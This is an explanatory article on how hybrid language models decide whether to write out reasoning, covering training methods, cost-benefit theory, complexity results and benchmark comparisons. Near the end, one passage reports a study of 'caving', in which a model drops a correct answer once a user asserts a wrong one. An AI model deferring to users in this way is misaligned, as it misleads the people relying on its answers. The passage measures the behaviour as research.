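# When Language Models Choose to Reason Explicitly, and How Training Shapes That Choice Across Tasks

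## What it means for a model to choose whether to reason

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Many current models, called hybrid models, can either write out their reasoning before answering or answer directly. Some hybrid models let the user choose, while others choose for each prompt, and their choices depend heavily on how developers trained them.

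*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) includes an example of each form of response from its 7-billion-parameter hybrid model. The first prompt is a competition problem, to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| given that |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model worked through the problem in a marked stretch of text and then gave the correct answer, 17, which the polynomial 8x² − 8x + 1 attains. The second prompt is "Can you help me please?" The model wrote no working and replied with a question about what the user needed.

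Two models of similar size, without the hybrid training, each did badly on one of the prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which always reasons, wrote several short paragraphs about the greeting, including a draft reply and a note to keep it concise, before producing much the same single line. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, handled the greeting well but got the maths problem wrong, answering 5. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often each behaviour occurs.

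### The parts of a response

Explicit reasoning is text in which a model works towards an answer before giving it. An older name for it is chain of thought, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answered immediately gave 27, but when it wrote out the steps (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9), it answered correctly. The definition covers only the written text. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the term "reasoning model" literally, because it means a model that outputs an intermediate trace, whether or not the process resembles human thought.

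Most recent models put this text in a reasoning block, between an opening and a closing think tag, and give the answer after it. A direct answer is a response whose block is empty or missing. It may still contain reasoning, because a model can also write out its working in the answer itself, as the chat model did on the competition problem.

The control token is the early token that determines whether a reasoning block follows, and its position depends on the design. In *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025), it is the first token of the output and is one of two special markers, one for long reasoning and one for a short response, which still shows some brief working. In *AdaCoT* (Lou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance project, every response begins with the opening think tag, and the control token comes immediately after it. If that token is a closing tag, the block is left empty, and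 any other token starts the reasoning.

Some researchers also use "control token" for a switch that the user types into the prompt. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) uses the term this way and compares the Qwen3 models with the switch on and off. Qwen3-8B scored 63% on a set of 2024 competition problems with thinking on and 24% with it off. Such a comparison measures how much reasoning helps a model, but not whether the model would have reasoned on its own, because the user had already made that choice.

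### The choice as a probability

Fang and colleagues write the behaviour of a hybrid model as a product of two factors:

π(c, a | x) = π(c | x) · π(a | x, c)

Here x is the prompt, c is the control token, and a is the rest of the response. The policy, π, is reinforcement learning's term for the probabilities with which a model produces its outputs. The first factor is the chance of picking a mode given the prompt. The second is the chance of a particular answer given the prompt and the mode.

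Suppose that on a certain question a model reasons with probability 0.3, is right 90% of the time when it reasons, and is right 60% of the time when it answers directly. Its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. Training could raise accuracy by improving either kind of answer. It could also raise accuracy to 0.9 by increasing the probability of reasoning from 0.3 to 1, without improving either kind of answer.

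In a real model, the first factor can take values throughout the range from 0 to 1. Fang and colleagues plotted it for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It was near 0 for problems that needed only straightforward computation, near 1 for problems with several conditions and concepts, and in between for others. When a prompt has an intermediate value, the model may produce a reasoning block on one run and not on the next.

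Here, "choose" does not imply that the model deliberates about whether to reason. The model generates the control token through the same next-token computation as every other token, normally without first writing any text that weighs the question. Developer documentation can suggest otherwise. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, for example, describes the company's Claude models as evaluating each request and deciding whether to think. This describes the behaviour from outside, and a learned probability is enough to produce it.

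Lou and colleagues built a "meta-reasoning" variant that began each response with a written assessment of the question as straightforward or relatively complex, then either answered directly or reasoned first. On 1,000 everyday prompts labelled for whether they needed reasoning, the variant's decisions matched the labels 85.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the same model without the assessment. The team still left it out of their later experiments because the assessment adds tokens to every response, and most everyday queries were already getting direct answers.

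### Measuring how often a model reasons

The reasoning rate is the share of responses to a set of prompts that contain a non-empty reasoning block. Lou and colleagues, who call it the triggering rate, define it as the mean of an indicator. Let hᵢ be 1 if response i has a non-empty block and 0 if it does not. Over N responses the rate is

T = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

If a model reasons explicitly on four of five maths problems and none of five factual questions, its maths rate is 80%, its factual rate is zero, and its overall rate T is 4/10, or 40%. At the same rates, the model's expected overall rate on nine maths problems and one factual question would be 72%. A reasoning rate therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model. For example, one of Lou and colleagues' models averaged 53.3% across 15 benchmarks but 3.18% on queries from mobile users.

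An average also doesn't show how a model distributes its reasoning across prompts. A model with a 50% rate could always reason on half the prompts and never on the rest, or it could choose at random each time. Fang and colleagues tested a baseline close to the random case, a router that sent questions at random to a reasoning or a non-reasoning model. On MATH-500, the router used reasoning for 48% of problems and got 76% right, while their trained hybrid model reasoned on 52% and got 82% right. Some of that gap may come from better answers within each mode, which reinforcement learning had also trained, so the comparison does not isolate the value of choosing well.

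How long a model reasons can change independently of whether it reasons. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) distinguishes concise thinking, which shortens the reasoning, from adaptive thinking, which triggers it only for some inputs. On the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the *Thinkless* model and the model it started from both reasoned every time, but *Thinkless* averaged 7,099 tokens per response, compared with 18,063 for the original model. Someone looking only at this roughly 60% drop might wrongly conclude that the model had begun to skip reasoning.

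### How training changes the probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to a prompt, a program or a second model scores each one, and an update to the parameters makes the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less so. For maths and code, the score can simply be 1 for right and 0 for wrong because, as Raschka explains, a symbolic maths checker or a set of unit tests can check the answer. This kind of score, called an outcome reward, depends only on whether the final answer is right, regardless of what the reasoning block contains or whether there is one.

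A score needs something to compare it with. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the comparison from the other answers to the same prompt. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of that answer's tokens, and a negative one lowers it. An older method, proximal policy optimization, estimates the baseline by training a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO avoids that extra computation because it doesn't train a second network.

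Suppose a hybrid model answers one maths question four times. It is right both times it reasons and one of the two times it answers directly. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, including the control token that selects reasoning or a direct answer. The reasoning token therefore gets +0.58 twice, while the direct-answer token gets +0.58 once and −1.73 once. This favours reasoning for this prompt, even though the reward contains no term for reasoning.

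If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question about which mode to use. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes the one exception, a separate term in the objective that keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. Groups in practice are larger than four (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question), so groups that are all right or all wrong are less common on questions of medium difficulty.

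GRPO can compare the two modes only if both appear among the samples. Developers usually ensure this beforehand with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict example responses token by token. This teaches the model both formats and can also teach it a good deal about when to use each, depending on how the developers pair prompts with responses.

Fang and colleagues gave the model a long and a short response to every prompt, so their examples did not link any kind of question to a mode. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* used 1.7 million examples that paired maths, code and science questions with reasoning, and simple queries from real chat logs with direct answers. Lou and colleagues had an auxiliary model label each query using principles that included complexity and domain, and about 67% of the fine-tuning examples were labelled for reasoning.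 A model trained on data like the last two sets may already reason more often in some domains than in others when reinforcement learning begins. This matters when judging any later claim that a model learned for itself which subjects call for reasoning.

### Two meanings of difficulty

Researchers often describe hybrid models as reasoning on hard prompts and skipping reasoning on easy ones. "Hard" can mean that direct accuracy, the model's accuracy when it answers without reasoning, is low. It can also mean that the gain from reasoning, which is accuracy with reasoning minus direct accuracy, is large.

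Lou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model never to reason and another always to reason, and published their scores on each benchmark. The last two columns below are derived from those scores.

| Benchmark | Never reasons | Always reasons | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10.3 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 88.7 | 97.3 | 8.6 | 76% |
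| AIME 2024 | 33.3 | 84.7 | 51.4 | 77% |

Of the three benchmarks, SimpleQA has the lowest accuracy without reasoning, but it also gains the least from reasoning, because a model that has not stored an obscure fact can rarely derive it. On MATH, the never-reasoning model already gets nearly nine problems in ten right, yet reasoning removes about three quarters of the remaining errors. AIME has both low accuracy without reasoning and a large gain from it. These figures compare two separately trained models, so they only approximate the gain within a single hybrid model, but differences in training are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between SimpleQA and AIME.

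Within one subject, reasoning tends to help most on the questions that a model often gets wrong when it answers directly. Wei and colleagues found that written steps more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems on which direct answers did poorly, but made little difference or did harm on single-step problems. Across subjects, low direct accuracy is a less reliable sign that reasoning will help. When reasoning carries a penalty, a model therefore does best to reason where the gain exceeds the penalty, rather than wherever its direct accuracy is low. Both direct accuracy and the gain from reasoning depend on the model, so a question that one model needs to work through may be routine for a stronger one.

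### From prompting to models that decide

In 2022 users had to ask for explicit reasoning, which Wei and colleagues obtained by putting as few as eight worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's o1 popularised models that reason by default in September 2024, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) followed in January with a published training recipe that rewarded correct answers and the use of think tags. In February 2025 Anthropic released what *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) calls the first hybrid reasoning model on the market, able to respond almost instantly or think at length. Research on training models to choose whether to reason, including *Thinkless* and *AdaCoT*, came out that May, and by July Zhu and Li could list eight hybrid or adaptive releases from Alibaba, Nvidia, Tencent and others. According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, developers had to turn thinking on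 and set a token budget for Claude models up to Opus 4.5, whereas Opus 4.6 can decide for each request whether to think and how much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, lets developers adjust reasoning through five or six effort settings per model. Anthropic keeps adaptive thinking always on for Claude Fable 5.2.

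## When reasoning is worth its cost, in theory

Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and pays a fixed price c whenever it reasons first. (Here c is a price, not the control token of the earlier formula.) Let d be its direct accuracy on a question and r its accuracy with reasoning. A direct answer earns d on average, and a reasoned answer earns r − c, so reasoning pays only when

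r − d > c

In words, the gain from reasoning has to exceed its price. At c = 0.05, reasoning must correct more than one answer in twenty.

| Question | d | r | Gain | Reward if direct | Reward if reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Middling | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Hopeless | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Reasoning is worth the 0.05 penalty only on the middling question. On the easy question, the model makes almost no errors for reasoning to correct. Reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 1 − d, where d is the accuracy of answering directly, so with this penalty a model should answer directly whenever d is above 0.95. On the hopeless question, the model makes plenty of errors, but reasoning corrects hardly any of them. The ideal reasoning rate therefore rises from near zero and then falls again as questions go from easy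 to hopeless. Without the penalty, reasoning would be the better choice in all three rows, though by only 0.01 in two of them.

If a model reasons with probability p, its average reward is d + p(r − d − c), where d is the average reward for answering directly, r is the average reward for answering after reasoning, and c is the amount deducted for reasoning. This is linear in p, so the model does best by always reasoning when r − d is greater than c and never reasoning when it is less. If the two are equal, every value of p gives the same average reward.

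In practice, a model has only the prompt to go on when it decides whether to reason. Suppose it cannot tell hopeless questions from middling ones, and nine in ten are hopeless. The average gain from reasoning is then (9 × 0.01 + 0.45) / 10 = 0.054, just above the minimum that justifies reasoning, so the model does best to reason on all of them. The reasoning rate falls on the hardest questions only if the model can recognise hopeless ones in advance.

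The break-even rule is a simple case of rational metareasoning, a theory that Russell and Wefald developed in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the resulting decision minus the cost of computing. When no computation has positive value, the agent stops and acts. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same quantity to language models. In the full theory, the agent can decide after every step whether to keep computing, whereas a model that uses a control token chooses only once whether to reason.

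### Why written steps can add accuracy

For some problems, the gain from reasoning follows from the model's architecture. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. One layer can combine information from many earlier tokens at once, but the layers run one after another. A model with 32 layers therefore gets 32 rounds of computation before it outputs a token. That token then joins the input, and the next 32 rounds can build on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that depth limits the number of serial computations in a direct answer, while T intermediate tokens raise the limit to T.

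Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their number of gates grows at most polynomially. AC⁰ is the smaller class without majority gates. The table gives the main results for an input of n tokens, taken from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

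| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in AC⁰ | Each number has a constant number of bits |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Each number has about log n bits |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | About log n bits, standard attention |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others | About log n bits, idealised attention, a modified normalisation step |
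| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | As in the row above |

A finite-state machine reads its input once with a fixed amount of memory, which is enough to track, for example, a piece's position through a list of moves. Li and colleagues also proved that a constant-precision transformer with T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

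These results leave a gap, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Claims that a particular problem is too serial for a direct answer usually rest on the conjecture that TC⁰ does not contain NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with log n. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) avoids the conjecture for one task, which applies L functions in sequence, each to the output of the one before. It proves that a model with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of n to answer directly, whereas a one-layer model can do the task with L written steps and far fewer parameters. The result is mainly of mathematical interest, because for two layers and a million-token prompt, the formula rules out only models whose width measure (heads × head dimension × bits) is below about 1.06, and every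 real model far exceeds that.

### What happens when the reasoning is removed

Most of these theorems concern what some transformer could do with intermediate tokens, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) bounds how accurate an already trained transformer can be without them. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best average accuracy that a TC⁰ circuit of given depth and size can reach. A transformer that runs a constant number of times is such a circuit. So however it was trained, its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling if someone replaces its reasoning with text that does not depend on the content of that reasoning, such as filler or a repeat of the question.

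The main test is the word problem of A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. The task is to take a list of n permutations and find the single permutation that results from applying them in order, like following five cups through a series of shuffles. The order matters, so counting how often each shuffle occurs is not enough. With written steps the problem is easy, since each new arrangement depends only on the last one and the next shuffle. Without them, if a slightly strengthened form of the conjecture about NC¹ is true, accuracy on long inputs can be practically no higher than 1/60, the accuracy of a random guess.

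Small transformers matched the prediction. When trained to write out the running product, they solved every problem of up to 128 permutations. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Models trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone also depended on their reasoning, scoring 71% to 80% with it and no more than 1.9% without it. Models that wrote only every second running product, or fewer, stayed at chance.

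When trained to answer without steps, with the correct running product given at every position, two-layer models could follow about 8 permutations, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110. This is good evidence that depth was the constraint.

The evidence from larger models shows that they relied on their reasoning, but not that the task required it. With its full reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of A5 problems with four permutations and 29% with eight, while no Qwen3 model scored above 3% without reasoning. But the models did equally badly without reasoning on two other groups, for which the ceiling is 100%. Four permutations is also a very short input for a deep network.

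On MATH-500, replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting it. This fits another of the team's theorems, that a model needs only one more pass to read the answer from finished reasoning.

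These low scores are a poor estimate of a hybrid model's direct accuracy, because He and colleagues forced immediate answers from models that normally reason first. A hybrid model's direct answers may also contain some working, which the theorems count as intermediate tokens.

### From worst cases to ordinary prompts

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve some serial problems at the input lengths people use, even if it can't solve them at unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that 32 layers are enough to simulate any finite-state machine on inputs of up to 107 tokens, and 80 layers on inputs of up to 440,000. Depth may therefore not limit models on many prompts that look like step-by-step problems.

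Even when parameters that solve a problem exist, training may not find them. One of the groups that He and colleagues tested, A4 × Z5, has a ceiling of 100%, but their models without written steps reached only 25% on long inputs because training did not find the solution. A trained model may therefore gain from reasoning even on problems that it could in principle answer directly. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating the formal results to trained models as a central challenge for the field.

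The theorems also don't determine how often a model reasons. They limit how accurate a model can be without intermediate tokens, but a model that answers every long A5 problem directly and is right one time in sixty is consistent with all of them. Nobody knows this limit for everyday requests, or even for MATH-500. Applying the break-even rule to such prompts requires measurements of d and r, and a price.

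### Recalling a stored fact

Recalling a birthplace is more like looking up an entry in a table than following a series of shuffles. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that a single-layer transformer can answer every question in a synthetic recall task if its parameter count grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Recall leaves little for extra reasoning steps to compute, which fits the gain of only 1.9 points on SimpleQA in Lou and colleagues' pair of models.

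Reasoning can still help a model recall a fact it has stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with direct answers to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions. The length mattered, since a single repetition helped less.

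This is consistent with the A5 results because, as He and colleagues point out, filler lets a model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. It can therefore help with a lookup but not with a long series of dependent steps.

The content of the reasoning also helped. Gekhman and colleagues found that it often contained facts related to the question. When they gave the model a short list of those facts and turned reasoning off, most of the benefit remained, measured by whether at least one of several sampled answers was right.

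*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model could not reliably produce when answering directly.

If reasoning is worthwhile only when it yields a gain of more than 0.05, the gain in Lou and colleagues' models would not justify it, but both gains from filler in Gemini 2.5 Flash would. The contrast between recall and calculation is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how well a model retrieves facts without help.

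### When rewarding answers can teach a model to think

An outcome reward gives no credit for reasoning, so it is not obvious why training on it should produce any. Hanna and Corrado (2025) address this in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* with a "thought MDP". A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The thought MDP adds a thought state and thought actions, which change only the thought state and earn no reward. In a language model, the thought state is the reasoning written so far, and each thought action adds a token to it.

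Every step, including a thought, multiplies later rewards by a discount γ below 1. A policy that takes k thoughts before acting therefore receives only γᵏ of the value it would get by taking the same action immediately. This means an optimal policy never thinks, and thinking can increase reward only while the policy is still imperfect.

Let v(s, τ) be the expected future reward in environment state s with thought state τ. Suppose that training compares all the available actions and switches from acting immediately to a thought that leads to τ′. Then γ · v(s, τ′) must exceed the value of every ordinary action, which implies

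v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

The starting policy must therefore already act better from τ′ than from τ. The proof assumes that each thought has a fixed effect, that rewards are never negative, and that some reward is reachable from every state. It establishes the direction of one update but does not predict the reasoning rate at the end of training.

In the paper's example, an agent is in a corridor of ten positions with a goal at the right end. Its initial policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the better thought state and then walks right. After four rounds, it skips the thought when it is near the goal, and after ten, it walks right from every position without thinking.

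With a discount of γ = 0.9 instead of a fixed penalty, up to seven thought steps are worthwhile on the middling question from the first table, because 0.85 × 0.9⁷ is still above 0.40. Up to three are worthwhile on the hopeless question, although a fixed penalty of 0.05 ruled out reasoning on it altogether. GRPO in its basic form has no discount, so delay does not reduce the reward, and the proof that optimal policies never think does not apply.

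That proof also assumes the agent can learn to take the later, better action immediately, which a transformer may be unable to do. On a long A5 problem, one forward pass cannot compute the answer that a hundred written steps would reach, so thinking remains the better choice even after training. Hanna and Corrado leave the effect of limited capacity as an open question.

To test whether language models meet the condition, the researchers asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 7.2% when the models answered directly, and from 28.5% to 96.1% when the prompt already contained the correct partial sums. Every model did better with the partial sums, but the researchers had supplied them and left only the last addition. The experiment therefore does not show how often the models would have produced the correct partial sums themselves. It also involved no reinforcement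 learning.

A second experiment did train an agent, in a five-by-five grid. The agent first learned by imitation to walk to one corner after producing the symbol A and to the opposite corner after producing B. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order. The agent learned this task much faster when it could produce the symbols, and agents without the imitation training never learned it. The successful agent produced A, walked to the first corner, produced B and walked to the second. This is direct evidence for the theory, though from a very simple environment.

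Whether thinking helps also depends on how often the starting policy thinks. For tasks with a single goal and two thought states, let p₁ be the chance of success after the useful thought, p₀ the chance without it, and q the chance that the agent has that thought. Hanna and Corrado proved that thinking lowers an upper bound on the difficulty of learning if q · p₁ > p₀. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.01, this condition holds only if q exceeds 5%.

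Whether a model learns to reason step by step also depends on its training questions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified one-layer transformer trained to find the end of a chain of linked points, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. If enough training examples started near the end of the chain, the model learned to follow the links one by one, and this carried over to longer chains. Without such easy examples, its behaviour stayed almost unchanged even after exponentially long training.

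## How much reasoning helps on different kinds of task

The break-even rule requires two measurements: a model's accuracy with reasoning and its accuracy without it. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) made a large early collection of such pairs. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with prompts for an immediate answer, which gave 1,218 comparisons.

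Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other kinds of task together, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. The team then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and saw the same pattern. Gains reached 41.6 points on MATH and 66.9 on GSM8K, but were close to zero on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. Of 182 model-dataset pairings on knowledge, commonsense or informal reasoning, 59 showed a statistically significant gain, 26 of them on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro.

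MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, so its overall gain from reasoning doesn't show which kinds of question benefited. Sprague and colleagues divided the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. Because this division depends partly on the response, it can't be made until the model has answered, which is too late to help decide whether to reason explicitly.

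Another experiment separated planning from calculation. Models first turned a maths or logic problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. They then answered immediately, worked through the plan in text, or had a program execute it. For many models and datasets, the plan alone accounted for less than half of the gain from reasoning. Working through the plan in text did much better than answering immediately, and executing it with a program usually did best. This fits the theory that written steps mainly add serial computation.

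### Maths and symbolic tasks in newer models

The models in that study reasoned because they were prompted to. Newer models trained to reason still gain a lot from it on hard maths. Lou and colleagues' two models, for example, differed by 51 points on AIME. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, on which extra reasoning generally helped with algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. The benchmark also includes 72 domains where reasoning helped little or not at all.

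Reasoning does not always help on symbolic tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on character-level tasks, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same with thinking on and off on four tasks where it was already close to perfect, and thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at palindromes. The models could already do most of the computation in these tasks without thinking.

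### Tasks that depend on images

A maths question usually states everything needed to answer it, whereas a visual question also requires the model to read the image correctly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test with 85 questions of 17 types. The tasks include following one rope through a tangle and counting the copies of a shape. The images contain too much irregular detail for a short description to capture, so the solver has to look back at them repeatedly. Three people averaged 96.1% on the test.

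GPT-5.5 answered 2 of the 85 questions correctly (2.4%) without reasoning and 9 (10.6%) at its highest effort setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per question. It also got 2 right without reasoning when the team removed the image, so the image did not make its direct answers more accurate. Higher effort settings did not improve Claude Fable 5's accuracy, though they cost up to 31 times as much per question.

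GPT-5.5's gain of 8.2 points would outweigh a fixed penalty of 0.05 for reasoning, but a penalty that grew with the amount of reasoning could easily cancel it. The gain also comes from only seven questions.

The errors suggest the models misread the images. On three tasks that required following a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps and never reported a whole path correctly. When Zhang and colleagues let models write and run image-processing code, GPT-5.5 reached 37.6% and Fable 5 rose from 3.5% to 50.6%. Code could measure some of what the models had missed, but it often failed on realistic textures.

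More reasoning had a larger effect in *CaveBench* by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), which simulates 20 pieces of physical apparatus. A model receives a description of the apparatus, a list of possible controls, and seven images from inside the apparatus, one from before and six from after a series of hidden operations. It must name every control used at each of the six steps, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

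Lin and colleagues ran two models at low and high reasoning effort on the same 200 questions. With high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect on Sol also varied by device. Its score rose from 4 to 10 out of 10 on a set of driven pendulums, but fell from 7 to 5 on a device that shows mechanical load through patterns of light. With ten questions per device, a fall of two could easily be chance.

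Lin and colleagues suggest that higher effort may bring more image details into the reasoning without making the model interpret them correctly, but they did not test this. The initial limit on output length was the same at both settings, so longer reasoning may have reached it more often, although some responses were completed with a second call. Both settings allowed reasoning, so the results measure the effect of reasoning more, rather than the effect of reasoning compared with answering directly.

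### Scientific judgement

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise and correct for a faulty scientific model. Each task provides a plate of unknown material, data from one heating experiment and a simulator of heat flow. The language model can design up to four more experiments, then must report three thermal properties, each with a range that it estimates has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

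In 38 of the 66 tasks used to compare effort settings, the simulator left out some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. Fitting it to the data could then look successful and still give the wrong properties. For a reported range from l to u, on a logarithmic scale, the score is

score = (u − l) + 40 × (distance from the true value to the range)

The distance is zero if the range contains the true value, and lower scores are better. A narrow range scores well only if it is right. For example, if the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, while a range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66.

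The table shows the results on the 38 tasks with missing physics. Coverage is the share of true values that fell inside the reported ranges.

| Model | Settings compared | Coverage | Change in score | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Default, maximum | 62% → 93% | 23 times better | 3,500 → 75,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Default, maximum | 56% → 89% | 7.7 times better | 2,700 → 86,100 |
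| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Default, maximum | 49% → 90% | 11 times better | 7,400 → 95,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Low, default | 80% → 99% | 12 times better | 2,800 → 20,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Default, maximum | 94% → 100% | 2.1 times better | 3,300 → 19,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Thinking off, on | 39% → 45% | None detected | 8,200 → 12,200 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Thinking off, on | 22% → 21% | None detected | 800 → 8,200 |
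| Muse Glimmer 30B | High, extra high | 20% → 17% | None detected | 15,900 → 20,000 |

Weston and colleagues preregistered the main test, which used Opus. Opus identified the missing physics in 35% of runs at its default setting and 93% at its maximum, so the extra reasoning changed its diagnosis of the problem as well as its numbers. Gemma wrote ten times as much with thinking on but did no better. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default, almost as many as Opus at maximum, but its coverage was only 38%.

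The gain from reasoning depends on both the kind of task and whether a model can use the extra steps to find and correct its mistake. Only some of these models improved, even though they all faced the same tasks.

### Calculation compared with knowledge

Models often abandon a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (*Many Biases, One Circuit*, 2026) call this "caving". They took questions that Tulu-3-8B otherwise answered correctly, added the sentence "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong, and measured how often the model switched to X with and without reasoning first.

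Reasoning before answering reduced caving from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on general knowledge questions. These figures pool two versions of the model, from before and after its final stage of reinforcement learning. In the later version, reasoning reduced caving on arithmetic from 90% to 1%, but the rate on knowledge questions was still 65% with reasoning.

A likely explanation is that the model can recalculate a sum and find that the user's suggestion is wrong, whereas reasoning about a remembered fact may not give it an independent check. Gupta and colleagues expected the caving rate to fall between those two levels on questions that a model could partly work out, but the rates were 4% and 12%, below the expected range of 18% to 68%. The evidence therefore supports a difference between two sets of questions in one fairly small model, but not a steady relationship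 between caving and how much of the answer the model can calculate.

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) compares medicine with maths less directly, because it tests 7-billion-parameter models trained by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and does not switch reasoning on and off. In maths, average accuracy was 40.5% before this training, 51.9% after fine-tuning and 61.7% after reinforcement learning. In medicine, the paper ranks fine-tuning first but reports the same average, 49.8%, for both methods, so the ranking is uninformative.

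The medical evidence comes mainly from an analysis of individual reasoning steps. It measured the share of steps whose factual content agreed with medical textbooks, as judged by GPT-4o, and how much each step increased a separate model's confidence in the correct answer. On four of five medical benchmarks, final accuracy correlated more closely with factual correctness than with the increase in confidence (0.90 versus 0.47 on PubMedQA, for example). This is consistent with medicine depending more on knowledge, but the analysis covers trained versions of only two base models, and the paper has no factual measure for maths to compare with.

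### Computation, missing knowledge and exceptions

In most of these results, reasoning seems to help when a model has the information it needs and must work something out from it, and to help less when the model lacks a fact or has misread an image.

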